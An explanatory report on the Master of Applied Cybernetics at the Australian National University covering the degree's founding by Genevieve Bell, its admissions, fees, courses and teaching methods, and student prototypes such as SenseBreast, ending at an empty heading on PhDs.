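# The Master of Applied Cybernetics at the Australian National University

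## What is the degree, why was it created, and who is admitted?

The Master of Applied Cybernetics is a postgraduate degree at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. It takes one year of full-time study, or 18 months for the Advanced degree, which adds a research project. It aims to train people to safely, responsibly and sustainably design, build and manage systems that contain artificial intelligence. The ANU School of Cybernetics, which runs the degree, admits at most 20 students a year and calls it the world's only master's degree in applied cybernetics. The first students started in February 2019.

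Cybernetics is the study of steering and feedback in systems made of people, machines and their surroundings. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the word its modern sense in the 1940s. In a heated room, for instance, someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. The thermostat measures the air temperature, switches the heater on if the room is too cold, and switches it off once the room is warm enough. If the person still feels cold, they turn the dial up and the loop starts again. Cybernetics studies that whole loop, including the person and the room. The School's definition, quoted in the John Monash Foundation's *John Monash Scholars design a world-first graduate program*, likewise treats humans, technology and the physical environment as one system connected by feedback loops.

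In a cyber-physical system, software senses the physical world and acts on it. A simple example is a traffic light that changes sooner when a sensor in the road detects waiting cars. Drones, self-driving vehicles and smart electricity grids are more complex examples.

### A new branch of engineering

The degree began with the appointment of Genevieve Bell, a cultural anthropologist who came to ANU from the chip maker Intel in 2017 after working in Silicon Valley for 18 years. The university gave her a new institute to lead, as Technology Decisions reported in *Institute part of ANU's 10-year tech plan*. Data61, the data-science arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, co-founded it. It was called the 3A Institute, for autonomy, agency and assurance. Autonomy covered how to design for a world of machines that act on their own, agency covered how much power to act people should give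 those machines, and assurance covered how to keep people safe, in which Bell included risk, indemnity, privacy and trust.

The Institute's aim was to found a "new branch of engineering" that would take AI safely to scale. In an interview for Microsoft's *3A Institute charts path to responsible, ethical AI at scale*, Bell argued that AI was moving out of phones and computers and into traffic lights, lifts, vehicles and human bodies. She wanted people to see all of these as one class of object, which would need its own ways of thinking, building and regulating. Another argument was that a new kind of practitioner would emerge to manage cyber-physical systems, as engineers had for the steam engine and computer scientists had for the computer. The 3A Institute's *2021* (2020), a call for applicants, gave that practitioner's title as "name still forthcoming".

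One of Bell's ANU colleagues, who taught professional ethics, doubted that the three questions were new. In a blog account of Bell's September 2017 talk on the plan (Higher Education Whisperer, 2019), the colleague saw little difference between autonomy and agency, and pointed out that machines had acted on their own for decades and that engineers had always had to ask how safe a system should be. Each question is indeed old, but Bell's claim was more about teaching all three together in one program to people who would not otherwise meet them all.

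### Teaching first, research later

The Institute had planned three years of intensive case-study research before it taught anyone. Early in 2018, Bell decided not to wait, because she expected the world to have changed a great deal by 2021 and thought organisations needed trained people immediately, according to the 3A Institute's *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020). Students would help write the curriculum while they studied it.

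Bell later described how the degree came about in a speech that the Institute published in *Graduation of the #3Aifirstcohort and Director, Genevieve Bell's commencement address*. On 8 June 2018, she and two colleagues were sketching a week-long masterclass on an office window. A few days later, during a car journey, the dean of her college said the sketch sounded like enough for a master's degree. New courses at ANU usually took years to get through the committees. Bell's first timetable had the degree reaching the Academic Board in late October. She judged that this would never work in practice, so she aimed for the board's August meeting and planned backwards from that date. She announced the degree on 31 August, and applications opened on 3 September, less than three months after the sketch.

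The degree was created in haste, and when teaching began, a blogger at Higher Education Whisperer wrote that people rarely try to invent a discipline while teaching it, and succeed even more rarely. The blogger suggested that the students study earlier attempts. One was environmental studies at Griffith University, which survived, though its first chairman had to work out what the field was in the early 1970s. Another was the Bauhaus, the German design school, which suffered from internal conflict and outside pressure.

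### The first cohort

Bell had money for 10 students and hoped for 20 or 30 applications. After a slow start and a week's extension, she had 88 by ten o'clock on the last evening and 174 by midnight (Microsoft puts the number at 173). She asked the vice-chancellor, Brian Schmidt, for a loan to pay for five more places, then added a sixteenth place without telling him. Reading and arguing over the applications took a month. On 9 November 2018, Bell and a colleague, Katherine Daniell, called the successful applicants, about one in eleven of the total.

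The Institute wanted to pay for every student in the trial year, and all 16 received scholarships. Microsoft, the consulting firm KPMG and the investment bank Macquarie supported the scholarships, suggested ideas for students to explore and introduced them to industry. iTnews reported in *Microsoft, Macquarie Group and KPMG throw weight behind AI institute* that the companies became backers after the pilot curriculum had launched, which fits Bell's recollection that in November she had students and still needed "a way to pay for it all". Microsoft's warm account of the degree comes from a sponsor that renewed its support for a second year, with ANU matching the contribution.

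Teaching ran from February to November 2019, partly in a classroom that had been Bell's office. In early 2020 each student did a capstone, a final individual project with an industry or research partner. The cohort graduated online on 17 July 2020, during the pandemic.

### From experiment to School

The second cohort, also of 16, had a few weeks of classes in person before the university shut its campus and the Institute moved everything online. The Institute had recruited more widely that year, from a range of countries, to test whether the curriculum made sense outside Australia.

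The 3A Institute told applicants for the third intake that 2021 was their last chance to join the experiment, because it would "stabilise" the degree in 2022. This took longer than promised, and Daniell, who by then convened the degree, described the 2022 intake to the John Monash Foundation as "the fourth prototype".

By that time the degree had moved to the ANU School of Cybernetics, which grew out of the 3A Institute and dates its official founding to 1 January 2021. The School's year-end review, *2024 Pause* (2024), reported on the degree's sixth year, and *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025) reported that the degree had passed a "thorough review". Another cohort was at work in 2026, when the School put the students' projects online in *2026 Masters Demo Day showcase* (2026).

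Student headcounts are available only for the first two years, and the figures for later years are plans. The John Monash Foundation's *3A Institute launches Master of Applied Cybernetics program for 2021* gave a limit of under 20 students for that year. The School's application packs for 2026 and 2027, both titled *Master of Applied Cybernetics*, give a range of about 12 to 20.

| Intake | Students | Places planned | Source |
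|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 16 | 10, then 15, then 16 | 3A Institute |
| 2020 | 16 | — | Microsoft |
| 2021 | — | under 20 | John Monash Foundation |
| 2022 to 2025 | — | — | — |
| 2026 | — | about 12 to 20 | ANU School of Cybernetics |
| 2027 | — | about 12 to 20 | ANU School of Cybernetics |

A dash marks a missing figure. Graduate counts would not be a reliable substitute, because students who move to the Advanced degree finish later. Many of the 2025 students moved to that degree, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026).

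### How the School chose students for 2027

Applications for 2027 opened on 1 June 2026. The closing date was 21 August in the application pack and 28 August on the School's web page. Applicants had to send:

- a CV with their qualifications, employment history, interests outside work and at least two referees;
- a cover letter of at most two A4 pages that addressed the selection criteria;
- a portfolio piece, their own work in any format, to show their interest in the degree;
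- proof of English proficiency, for international applicants.

The portfolio piece leaves the most room. Past applicants have sent essays, songs, poems, animations, game code and podcasts.

Under the criteria in the 2027 pack, the School gives more weight to applicants' past work than to their grades. It looks first for outputs that show "intellectual leadership", which may be publications, awards, policy briefings, training materials or products. It wants people who can explain complex ideas to different audiences, think laterally and critically, and work across disciplines. It also looks for resilience, flexibility, openness to calculated risk, and some professional, entrepreneurial or community contribution. Coding is not a prerequisite, since the degree teaches basic Python.

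A selection panel shortlists applicants from their documents, then interviews them in Canberra or by video. The 2026 interview dates were 9 to 13 September, with offers due in early October and acceptances later that month. Students must study full-time and in person, and the School will not hold a place for someone who cannot move to Canberra.

A first degree is not compulsory. The School assumes a level of knowledge that an applicant can reach in any of five ways:

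- an honours degree or higher qualification, with a grade average of 5 out of 7;
- an ordinary bachelor's degree with the same average and three years of relevant work at the top skill level of Australia's official classification of occupations;
- a score of at least 600 on the GMAT, the business-school admission test, with 5.0 in analytical writing, and eight years of relevant work;
- scores of at least 155 in both the verbal and the quantitative parts of the GRE, a general graduate admission test, with 4.0 in analytical writing, and eight years of relevant work;
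- 15 years of relevant work at the top skill level.

The last three are open to people without a degree who have had a long career. This list is not a formal requirement. The School encourages people who don't meet it to apply anyway, and the panel decides.

The 2027 intake appears to be going ahead. On 23 October 2026, the School's page showed that applications had closed. It still listed the fees and the February start, and had no cancellation notice.

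### Why a mix, and not only the best individuals

The John Monash Foundation wrote that the Institute selected students for the 2021 intake "on a cohort basis", so that the group would have a mix of backgrounds, experiences and demographics. The School still wants such a mix, and in the 2027 pack it defines diversity as covering age, gender, life experience, cultural background, and professional and personal interests.

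One reason for admitting students from different professions is the view that a cyber-physical system can involve hardware, law, habit and culture all at once, so no single profession understands all of it. A class of 16 software engineers would share the same blind spots. One project group in the first cohort had a systems engineer who had regulated medical devices, a theoretical chemist, a computer science teacher and a psychologist. Another reason is that students were supposed to help work out what the new field was, so their experience was part of the material. This idea has continued beyond the prototype years. The School registers the degree as a research project and, with their consent, lists students as co-investigators.

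In *Reflecting on 2 years of the 3A Institute*, Bell committed to seeking "unexpected and underrepresented people" as students and teachers for the degree.

The 3A Institute admitted that working with people who think differently occasionally led to "the most painful arguments", and the School now rates the degree a moderate psychosocial safety risk because of the relationships that form within a cohort. It is unclear how the panel weighs an applicant's merit against the balance of the group. The published criteria all concern the individual, and for scholarships the School ranks applicants on their portfolio, written application, CV and interview. If the panel does build a balanced group, a strong candidate could lose out for resembling another, and the School has not published a rule for that case.

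### Fees and scholarships

The first cohort studied on scholarships. The indicative annual fee for students starting in 2027 is A$39,925 if they are domestic and A$57,640 if they are international. The domestic fee is the same as in 2026, and the international fee is A$1,520 higher. The Advanced degree has the same annual fee but costs 50% more in total.

The listed fee may matter more to domestic students than it used to. The School said in its 2026 pack that it had given "most (if not all)" domestic students in earlier cohorts a Commonwealth Supported Place, for which the federal government pays part of the cost. The 2027 pack does not mention these places.

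The School's web page lists four scholarships, of which a student may hold only one:

- The **School of Cybernetics Scholarship** is open to any domestic or international student with an offer.
- The **School of Cybernetics Scholarship for Indigenous Students** has a tie-break: under its conditions (2025), the committee may prefer outstanding academic merit among equally ranked applicants.
- The **Florence Violet McKenzie Scholarship**, named after Australia's first female electrical engineer, is for people without a traditional higher education qualification (2025) who have equivalent experience. ANU lists one award, with up to A$5,000 for relocation.
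- The **Bill Hickson & Engineers Australia Scholarship** is for people eligible to join Engineers Australia (2025), the professional body, which funds it from Hickson's estate. The web page includes it, but the 2027 pack does not.

Applicants can choose to be considered for a scholarship when they apply for the degree, without a separate form. Under the conditions of the main award, *School of Cybernetics Scholarship* (ANU School of Cybernetics, 2025), the School states the value only in the letter of offer and pays it fortnightly, and the student pays any remaining tuition. The committee may decide not to make an award. The government's listing, Study Australia's *School of Cybernetics Scholarship*, gives the value as A$34,000 a year. If that holds for 2027, the scholarship would equal about 85 per cent of the domestic fee and 59 per cent of the international fee, not counting rent and food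 in Canberra.

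## What do students study, and how are they taught?

Students who start in February 2027 take four compulsory courses and no electives. These total 48 units, the standard full-time load for a year at ANU. In two of them, Framing Questions and Cybernetic Practice, students examine systems through readings and case studies. In the Build course, they learn how systems work by making them. The fourth course is a work placement, which carries no units.

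| Course | Units | When | Assessment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing Questions about Cybernetic Systems | 12 | Semester 1 | Leading a class on the readings 20%, group story 25%, portfolio 25%, research proposal 30% | ANU, 2026 |
| Cybernetic Practice | 12 | Semester 2 | Tutorial exercise 10%, essay 30%, portfolio 30%, industry project 30% | ANU, 2027 |
| Building Cyber-Physical Systems, part 1 | 12 | Semester 1 | Skills exercises 30%, individual prototype and reflective account 70% | ANU, 2026 |
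| Building Cyber-Physical Systems, part 2 | 12 | Semester 2 | Skills exercises 40%, group prototype and reflective account 60% | ANU, 2026 |
| Applied Cybernetics Professional Experience | 0 | After Semester 1 | Report 100%, pass or fail | ANU, 2027 |

The weightings for 2026 may change in 2027, and those for Cybernetic Practice are only indicative.

The ANU School of Cybernetics lists Cybernetic Practice in Semester 1 in its 2027 application pack, almost certainly by mistake. Students must pass Framing Questions before they can enrol in the course, and ANU's page for Framing Questions places the follow-on work in Semester 2. The listing would also give students three courses in Semester 1 at 20 hours a week each, a total of 60 hours, while the School asks for about 40.

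ANU expects about 130 hours of work for every 6 units, or 1,040 hours for the whole degree. The placement adds 140 hours, usually as four weeks of seven-hour days in winter or spring. Students can start it once they have passed Framing Questions and the first half of Build. The host may be a company, a government body, a community group, a start-up or a research organisation, and the School matches applicants to the openings. Students also submit written work, which the School calls a journal. In 2025, this was a 4,000-word reflective report, and ANU told students to spend most of it linking the placement to their courses and past experience, with only enough description to give context.

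### From 18 months to one year, and back again for some

An early listing gives the degree's length as a year and a half. The first cohort spent 2019 on courses and then did the capstone. For 2021, the ANU School of Cybernetics offered a one-year, 48-unit version with the same four courses as today, under slightly different names. A separate projects course, worth 6 to 24 units, covered longer internships and research, with 80% of the marks for a report and 20% for presentations.

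The Advanced degree again gives students the option of studying for 18 months. Students first enrol in the standard degree and can apply to transfer after they pass the first semester, according to TopUniversities. Those who transfer add a 24-unit research project, which takes one semester of full-time study.

For the project, students first write a plan of at most seven pages, built around one research question and worth 10% of the marks. The other 90% is for the result, which under ANU's 2026 rules can be a 20,000-word thesis, a creative work, a white paper or a business plan. Students who do not write a thesis must add 5,000 words explaining the theory behind the work and its relevance to cybernetics. Two people examine the result, one from the School and one from elsewhere in ANU.

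A student can also stop early. ANU awards a Graduate Certificate to those who leave after completing the first semester's 24 units.

### Questions before solutions

The 3A Institute built the degree on several principles, most of which are still easy to see in the assignments. Students should learn a technology's history, because its context helps explain its design. Their readings should come from diverse voices. Teaching should stay connected to organisations that already work with these systems. Students should be able to frame critical questions before they try to solve problems, and they should learn by doing.

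Framing Questions covers six themes, each for a fortnight: languages and perspectives, purposeful composition, cybernetics and cyber-physical systems, sensing and acting, data and networking, and algorithms and learning. ANU used almost the same six in 2021. In the first week of each fortnight, the class discusses a set of resources, and each small group runs one 80-minute session on them during the semester.

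Students work from a deliberately unusual mix of resources. The sample list includes Diana Forsythe's 1993 study of how AI researchers think about knowledge, a booklet on Aboriginal engineering, a patent, an artwork about the making of an AI system, a podcast, and a 1966 memo on a summer project in computer vision. Lecturers use original sources where they can, and students may add resources of their own.

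For the group story, each team draws one of four prompts at random, such as "shelter/structures", and picks a cyber-physical system linked to it. The team has five weeks to work out several possible pasts, presents and futures for that system. It then gives a 20-minute presentation on them, in any medium, and answers questions for 10 minutes. Students write the research proposal individually, in up to 4,000 words, and ask questions about a named system without having to answer them.

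Students keep a learning portfolio. One former student published theirs online at Cybernetic Forests as *What is applied cybernetics?* Its sections, called Cyber, Physical and Systems, each end with one idea the student planned to use in practice.

In Cybernetic Practice, students move on to analysing how people plan, build, run and regulate a system, what allows it to spread and what holds it back. They write an essay on method and do a project with industry. The project counts for less than it did in 2020, when a group research project was worth half of the marks.

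### An illustration: a flood sensor

A flood-warning system can illustrate the institute's three As (autonomy, agency and assurance). In this example, which does not come from the course, a council fixes a water-level sensor under a bridge. When the river reaches two metres, software lowers a boom gate across the road and texts people nearby.

- **Autonomy:** The software could close the road by itself, or it could alert a duty officer who closes it. The first is faster at three in the morning, but the officer might notice that a reading is wrong. If the software also adjusts the two-metre limit after each flood, the council may no longer know which rule is in force.
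- **Agency:** The council has to decide whether an ambulance driver may raise the gate, and whether the software may order an evacuation as well as close a road.
- **Assurance:** A branch can block the sensor and a battery can fail in a storm. The council needs regular tests, a rule for what the gate does when the signal drops out, and an answer to who pays if a driver enters the water because the gate stayed open.

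By 2020 the list had grown to six concepts, with "automation" replacing autonomy and interfaces, indicators and intents added. In the flood example, the intent might be to save lives or to keep the road open as long as possible. The indicators matter because a council that counts only the floods it detected will tend to set the limit too low and close the road too often. The interface includes the text messages, which residents may ignore after several false alarms and drive around the gate. The system could then fail to protect them even if the sensor measured the water accurately.

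The School still mentions autonomy, agency and assurance in its 2027 pack, along with measures of success and interfaces. ANU's 2027 page for Cybernetic Practice refers to safety, sustainability, responsibility and scale instead of naming the framework.

### How much AI safety and governance is there?

Students learn a good deal about the safety of whole systems in use. The second half of Build has two-week units on machine learning, the life cycle of a system, security and risk, AI interactions, and "graceful failures", or designing a system to do less damage when something goes wrong. The sample readings for Cybernetic Practice include papers on modelling faults and on repairing trust between people and machines, as well as a ProPublica investigation of the touch-screen steering on a US Navy ship where ten sailors died.

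Staff have also doubted that ethics is a complete answer. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *A taste of life as a 3Ai Masters student* (2020) describes how students that year read I. J. Good's paper "Ethical machines" and compared two versions of an early chatbot that played a psychologist. They tried to work out which version was older from clues such as vocabulary, gender bias and program size, and wrote short plays to help an actor reproduce a chatbot's reply. Their next task was to take the code apart and make the program more "ethical".

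A separate 6-unit course on assurance in the same year explained the quotation marks. ANU argued that the ethical guidelines some people hoped to program into AI would not be enough to make it safe, because ethics differ between cultures, change over time and remain in dispute. It said safe growth would also need risk management and an understanding of who makes the decisions. The argument is sound, but the course is not among the four in today's degree.

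The outlines for 2026 and 2027 list no session on AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), on testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, or on any particular AI law. They don't list large language models as a topic either, although the fortnight on AI interactions may well cover them. The newest sample reading for Framing Questions and Cybernetic Practice dates from 2019, before ChatGPT, though the full reading lists may be more recent. Going by the published material, the degree prepares students better for managing AI inside an organisation than for technical work on the safety of the most advanced models.

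Students may come across newer AI elsewhere in the School, outside the four courses. The School has a workshop and exhibition space for researchers, students and companies, where one activity teaches people to build a simple language model with paper grids and dice, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Cybernetic Studio*.

### Learning by building

The ANU School of Cybernetics has students build things because a system is easier to examine if you can imagine how someone designed and built it, according to its *Making and breaking things* (2020). The paper reports that this practical approach worked for most of the first cohort, whose members came from fields as different as theatre, economics and physics.

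ANU tells students that they should finish knowing enough to have accurate conversations about a system and to influence its design as part of a team, but that they will not be qualified programmers or computer scientists. In 2020, it also warned that "it is possible that every project will fail".

In the first semester each student designs a maker project, a working prototype. They present a design brief to a panel of experts from inside and outside the university, show the prototype at Demo Day, hand in documentation and answer questions from the teaching staff about how it works. In the second semester they follow similar steps in groups, and each group's system must have the potential to make a significant difference if it spread widely. Students get a group mark and are also assessed on their own contributions. They also complete three smaller exercises in the first semester and four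 in the second, and effort counts towards the mark.

Students may use generative AI, but the course staff want them to try each task alone first, because the tools "often generate wrong outputs". Anyone who uses one must explain what they used it for, why, and whether it helped. Students lose marks if they show only a shallow understanding.

The School has often rearranged the Build assessment, but the prototypes have kept much of their weight. The individual and group prototypes together were worth 45% of the marks in both 2022 and 2024. In 2025, when ANU set three smaller exercises, the group project alone was worth half of the second-semester marks. The 2026 outlines combine each prototype with the "Build Journey", the student's account of what they learned, so they no longer show how much the prototype alone is worth.

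### Three exercises from the Build course

In *The many machines of the Masters of Applied Cybernetics*, Mina Henein, a lecturer on the course, describes three exercises from the 2021 class. The 2026 outline does not list them, but they would fit in its fortnights on purposeful behaviour and sensors.

In the first week, students used a drawing robot called Harry the Plotter, which moves a pen along lines and curves set by code. Many had never programmed before. Their first task was to write one line of code to complete the letter A, and they went on to make art. Some drawings that worked in simulation came out wrong on paper, and the class kept a "hall of fame" for the strangest.

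Students then programmed the plotter to play tic-tac-toe. A camera and a computer vision system recognised the symbols on the board and their positions, the students' program chose the next move, and the plotter drew it. Together these formed a small but complete cyber-physical system, with a person in the loop. Parts of it failed, and the players had to make allowances for the machine. It was some students' first experience of a prototype, which is much less forgiving than a finished consumer product.

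**The robot maze.** Students had to program a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to escape from a maze using only a sensor that detected collisions. The class split into "iterators", who had little time to prepare but could run and fix their code repeatedly, and "planners", who had longer to think and could watch the iterators fail, but could run their own code only once. Only the iterators got the robot out, which surprised the staff.

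This was a class exercise, not a controlled experiment. There was only one group of each kind, and the groups differed in both preparation time and number of runs. The planners may have lost because planning was a poor method, or because they had only one try. Henein's lesson, that a machine never carries out commands quite as you expect, is still useful, but it applies best where failures do little harm. A robot can hit a cardboard wall 20 times without damage, but tuning a self-driving car that way on a public road would be dangerous.

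Students built their own sensor, a pinhole camera. They found a suitable box, cut a square opening, covered it with foil to make a shutter, and pricked a hole in the foil to act as the lens. They also measured the focal length and learned the physics of photography. Every picture depended on choices someone had made, such as the box and the size of the hole. The same is true of the flood sensor, where someone chose its height and how often to read it.

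The camera also introduced students to the idea of a black box, a system that people know only through its inputs and outputs. Most drivers, for example, can use a car without knowing how a crankshaft works. By making the camera, students could see how one such system worked and how much its users normally take on trust.

### Studying as a cohort

Students spend about 12 of their 40 hours a week in class and the rest reading, writing, discussing and working on projects, much of it together. In Framing Questions, for example, the two small-group tasks are worth 45% of the marks. The School warns that it will be very hard to keep a job alongside the degree, even one that does not clash with classes.

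The method depends on the mix of students the ANU School of Cybernetics selects. A student who has never written code can learn from a programmer in the group, and the programmer can learn from someone who has worked in law or the arts. But a bad working relationship is hard to avoid in a class of 12 to 20. The School cites the interactive teaching in its "moderate" psychosocial risk rating, but gives no figures on how often students come to harm.

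### The students as researchers

Students join a research project as co-investigators. The project is about how to teach the new field, and it follows an ethics protocol. The 3A Institute planned it for four cohorts over several years, but the School is continuing it with the 2027 intake.

The first cohort recorded their experiences in video diaries, surveys, review workshops and feedback sessions with staff. The Institute used these and the staff's reflections to change the courses and teaching methods during the year. It also turned some of the material into short courses, which it tried out in large Australian companies. The move online in 2020 gave staff an unplanned chance to compare what worked for different students in a remote classroom.

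Involving students in this way is useful because they notice problems that staff miss. But the staff who want to study the students may also mark their work, and students in such a small group could find it awkward to refuse. The 2027 pack includes a request for consent but no explanation of what happens if a student says no.

It is also hard to tell which feedback led to which change, because the Institute's account does not list the changes and the later course outlines do not explain theirs. The account shows that staff listened to students and revised the courses. It does not show whether later cohorts learned more as a result, because it includes no measured learning outcomes, such as test results from before and after a course.

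## What have students built, and where have graduates gone?

Students show their individual Build prototypes at a mid-year Demo Day and their group prototypes at another in November. The ANU College of Systems and Society (2024) invited visitors to a free exhibition of three group prototypes on 7 November 2024.

Students choose what to build, and many have chosen projects related to health, disability or the environment. Most of the public information about the projects comes from the School's Demo Day reports, which usually describe what a prototype is for and only sometimes how it works.

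### The first cohort

Some of the 2019 students had never written code or used a 3D printer. Staff from the 3A Institute and ANU's Makerspace workshop spent many hours helping them, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics. The finished objects therefore reflect that help as well as each student's own ability.

One group built a smart pill box for people with complicated medication schedules. Another made "cognitive cubes", a learning game that used computer vision to help players develop their reasoning. Another project was an augmented reality wall to connect communities with their leaders.

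A wayfinding app for the National Botanic Gardens helped visitors find new experiences while taking into account what the plants and animals might need. These aims can conflict. For example, if an app sends all visitors to the same rare flower, they may trample the ground around it.

### SenseBreast, from a joke to a prototype

The best documented project is SenseBreast, an early prototype of a breast prosthesis with sensors inside, for people who have had a mastectomy. In *Building a sensing prosthetic with the Raspberry Pi*, Kathy Reid traces it to a joke about asking a surgeon "How many USB ports can you give me?" when discussing reconstruction after breast cancer.

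Reid had to fit a computer, sensors and a battery into something a person could wear inside a bra. She started with a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, and a ready-made sensor board that sits on top. She then worked with Jon Oxer, an open-source hardware developer, on a custom board with the same kinds of sensors (motion, temperature, humidity and pressure), plus a gas sensor and a connection for a heart-rate monitor.

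The software is simple. *SenseBreast* (Reid, 2019) describes a script that takes readings for five minutes and writes them to disk. A scheduler starts the script again every five minutes, and another program graphs the readings.

The housing took several attempts. Reid made the first from acrylic render and linen, held together with paper clips. It was not at all comfortable, but it was good enough to justify continuing. For later versions, she took a cast of a breast in quick-drying silicone, supported it with plaster, and used the mould to make a lifelike form from slower-setting silicone. She carved out a recess for the electronics and added another silicone layer to keep them away from the wearer's skin. That layer probably also made the readings less accurate, because sensors behind silicone partly measure the inside of the prosthesis instead of the wearer.

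The computer also heated its own sensors. In one five-minute recording, which began just after the device started up, the temperature fell because the processor was cooling down after the work of starting up. Someone who saw only the graph could easily have attributed the drop to the wearer. Reid concluded that data is only part of a story, and that decisions based on it can be unreliable too. She also asked what would happen if a company sold a similar device and passed the wearer's data to a health insurer or an employer.

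Reid addressed the privacy problem by publishing the code and instructions so that other people could build the device themselves. The electronics are easier to reproduce than the body, because her instructions include a heading for the prosthetic form but no text under it. Most of the power sources she tried set off low-voltage warnings, which she thought people could generally ignore. Ignoring them is reasonable for a student prototype but would not be for a medical device.

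SenseBreast records sensor data but does not act on it, so the feedback loop closes only if a person looks at the graphs and changes something. Reid called it a "rudimentary" cyber-physical system. She suggested that later versions could measure how far patients can move after surgery, or look for links between air pressure and lymphoedema, a swelling that can follow cancer treatment. She presented the project at a Linux conference in 2020, but the public code last changed in September 2019, about two months after she first put it online.

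### Gas leaks, heartbeats and household bins

The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Master of Applied Cybernetics Virtual Demo Day* describes the 2021 group projects in technical detail, which the School has done for few other projects. One of them, the GLUG ("gas leaks under ground") Rover, is a four-wheeled robot that follows the route of a buried pipeline. It carries a sensor for methane, hydrogen or another chemical. If it detects a likely leak, it narrows the search to where the reading is strongest and alerts its operator. The students based the search pattern on how dogs track smells. They wanted landholders to be able to assemble a rover and check the pipes under their own land without relying on anyone else.

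The second group built artBeat, a web artwork in which each country on a world map pulses at the average heart rate of its users. People upload a recording from a wearable device and choose a country, and the software updates that country's average. The group planned to encrypt each recording and delete it immediately after the update. Old recordings can be deleted because the software needs only the previous average and the number of people included in it to add a new recording. For example, if nine people average 70 beats a minute and a tenth has 80, the new average is 71. The average represents only the people who took part, not the whole country.

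A third group worked on electronic waste. Australians often keep old devices at home because they do not know that they can recycle them or where to take them. The group's solution was SMARC, a "Smart Autonomous Recycling Cradle". The School writes much more about the waste problem than about the machine.

Students have built search robots more than once. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *2022* (2022), a year-end review, mentions sensing robots at that June's Demo Day. In 2024, a student built one that moved by itself, detected hazards and avoided collisions. The student hoped that later versions could help with search and rescue.

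The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Mastering Cybernetics* describes a wide range of other individual prototypes from 2024. Aura-mesh is a chair that measures the sitter's pulse and uses it to choose a mix of scent and sound during a six-minute session. If the mix relaxes the sitter, their pulse should change, and the system can then respond to that change. The Cybernetic Stream Table imitates a river so that visitors can try to predict how its course will change and see how often their predictions are wrong.

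The Binderella project rewards households for sending less waste to landfill. The reward could have side effects, since a household could earn it by putting its rubbish in a neighbour's bin instead of recycling more.

### Health and noise in 2025

Health and wellbeing was the main theme of the 15 individual prototypes in the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Prototypes for a better future*. One of the simplest, PAWS, has a sensor that measures the water in a pet's bowl and a display that alerts the owner. When the owner fills the bowl, the sensor registers the change, completing the feedback loop.

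Spirit Sentry is a more ambitious device, worn on the wrist and meant to protect people at risk in custody. The School does not explain what it senses or whom it alerts. Those details matter because the same data could lead to medical help for a prisoner or closer surveillance by guards, depending on who receives it.

In November, the students presented five group projects, which the ANU School of Cybernetics describes briefly in *Student Prototypes Dazzle at Demo Day*. A dash in the table marks a detail the School did not give.

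| Project | What it takes in | What it computes | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | — | — | 3D-printed robot transport for rural emergencies, before responders arrive |
| Lexi | Images | Computer vision, machine learning and an AI agent | A smart wardrobe that encourages creative and sustainable dressing |
| YourHealth | Health data and data about a worksite | Calculations on encrypted data | Control over one's own medical information |
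| Breath Connection | Signals from a wearable device | A custom AI model | Regulating the wearer's breathing |
| Cafe Ears | Surrounding sound | Which sounds match the user's choice | Less overwhelming noise in busy places |

YourHealth uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do calculations on data without decrypting it, such as adding up several people's readings. The technique suits a workplace, where an employer may need to know that conditions are safe but doesn't need each worker's medical history.

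Breath Connection seems to have grown out of SteadySync, a wearable that tracks and regulates breathing, which one of the project's three makers had built for the mid-year Demo Day. The group's version used knitted conductive thread. With Cafe Ears, a person who hears only the sounds they have selected might miss a fire alarm.

### Floods, a homeostat and rap in 2026

The ANU School of Cybernetics describes six individual projects from 2026. One is a flood detector that monitors how saturated the soil is. Wet ground absorbs less rain, so more water runs off into rivers. A soil sensor can therefore give an earlier warning than a gauge that measures the river's level. The warning is less certain, though, because saturated soil leads to a flood only if enough rain follows.

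Pear Pie is a modular home system that supports executive functioning, the mental skills people use to plan, start and finish tasks. It learns how each user's capacity rises and falls. Its maker drew on the homeostat, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in 1948 to show that a machine could return to stability without anyone telling it how. The homeostat had four linked electrical units, each with a needle that moved in response to the others. If a needle went outside its safe range, the unit switched to a new, randomly chosen setting, and this repeated until the whole machine settled.

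A home system needs to change its behaviour as the person changes, because a fixed schedule of reminders may suit someone on a good day and overwhelm them on a bad one. Pear Pie learns from the user rather than by random trial and error, which would be a poor way to adapt to a person. Its maker also had in mind the "curb-cut effect", in which a feature for disabled people ends up helping everyone, as dropped kerbs help people with prams.

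In Boom Bap, a person sets a beat, and the software detects its tempo, regulates the timing and generates rap to match. The person remains in the loop because they can change the beat when they hear the result.

The ANU School of Cybernetics' 2026 showcase covers only these mid-year projects. In mid-November, the School's news list had no report of a group Demo Day for the year.

### What happened to the prototypes afterwards?

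Most of the prototypes seem not to have been developed further after Demo Day. Visitors tried some of them there, but reports from the ANU School of Cybernetics describe no user trials with measured results and no prototype in regular use. The artBeat group had tested its system with a commercial wristband but had not yet opened it to the public. The School expected some of the 2019 prototypes to be "a memento of a life-changing year" and others to lead to further study.

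The projects are better evidence of what students learned to make than of any effect on public safety or health, which is not a failure for a course that teaches through building.

The clearest case of later use is a capstone that produced a way of analysing AI. Lorenn Ruster describes how it came about in *From Masters Capstone to PhD Candidate* (2021). In the first days of the 2020 course, she wrote a letter to herself that listed dignity as a subject to explore. For her individual prototype, she built a reminder device for her 91-year-old grandmother, who had dementia, and began to think about how technology could support a person's dignity.

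For her capstone, Ruster worked with the Centre for Public Impact, a non-profit, to study how governments' AI ethics documents treat dignity. She analysed documents from three jurisdictions using a model by Donna Hicks, a Harvard specialist in conflict resolution. Hicks divides dignity into ten elements, including safety, fairness and accountability. Ruster added a cybernetic view, in which dignity depends on relationships and feedback between people and institutions as well as on how one person treats another.

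The Centre published the work in March 2021. Paola Oliva-Altamirano, a data scientist at Our Community, then applied the resulting "Dignity Lens" to a tool she was making to classify data about grants. Ruster and a colleague from the Centre ran a workshop with her team. Ruster also quotes a message from Hicks calling the work "a masterpiece". Another organisation therefore found the framework worth trying, but Ruster does not report whether the framework changed the classifier.

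### From the master's degree to a PhD

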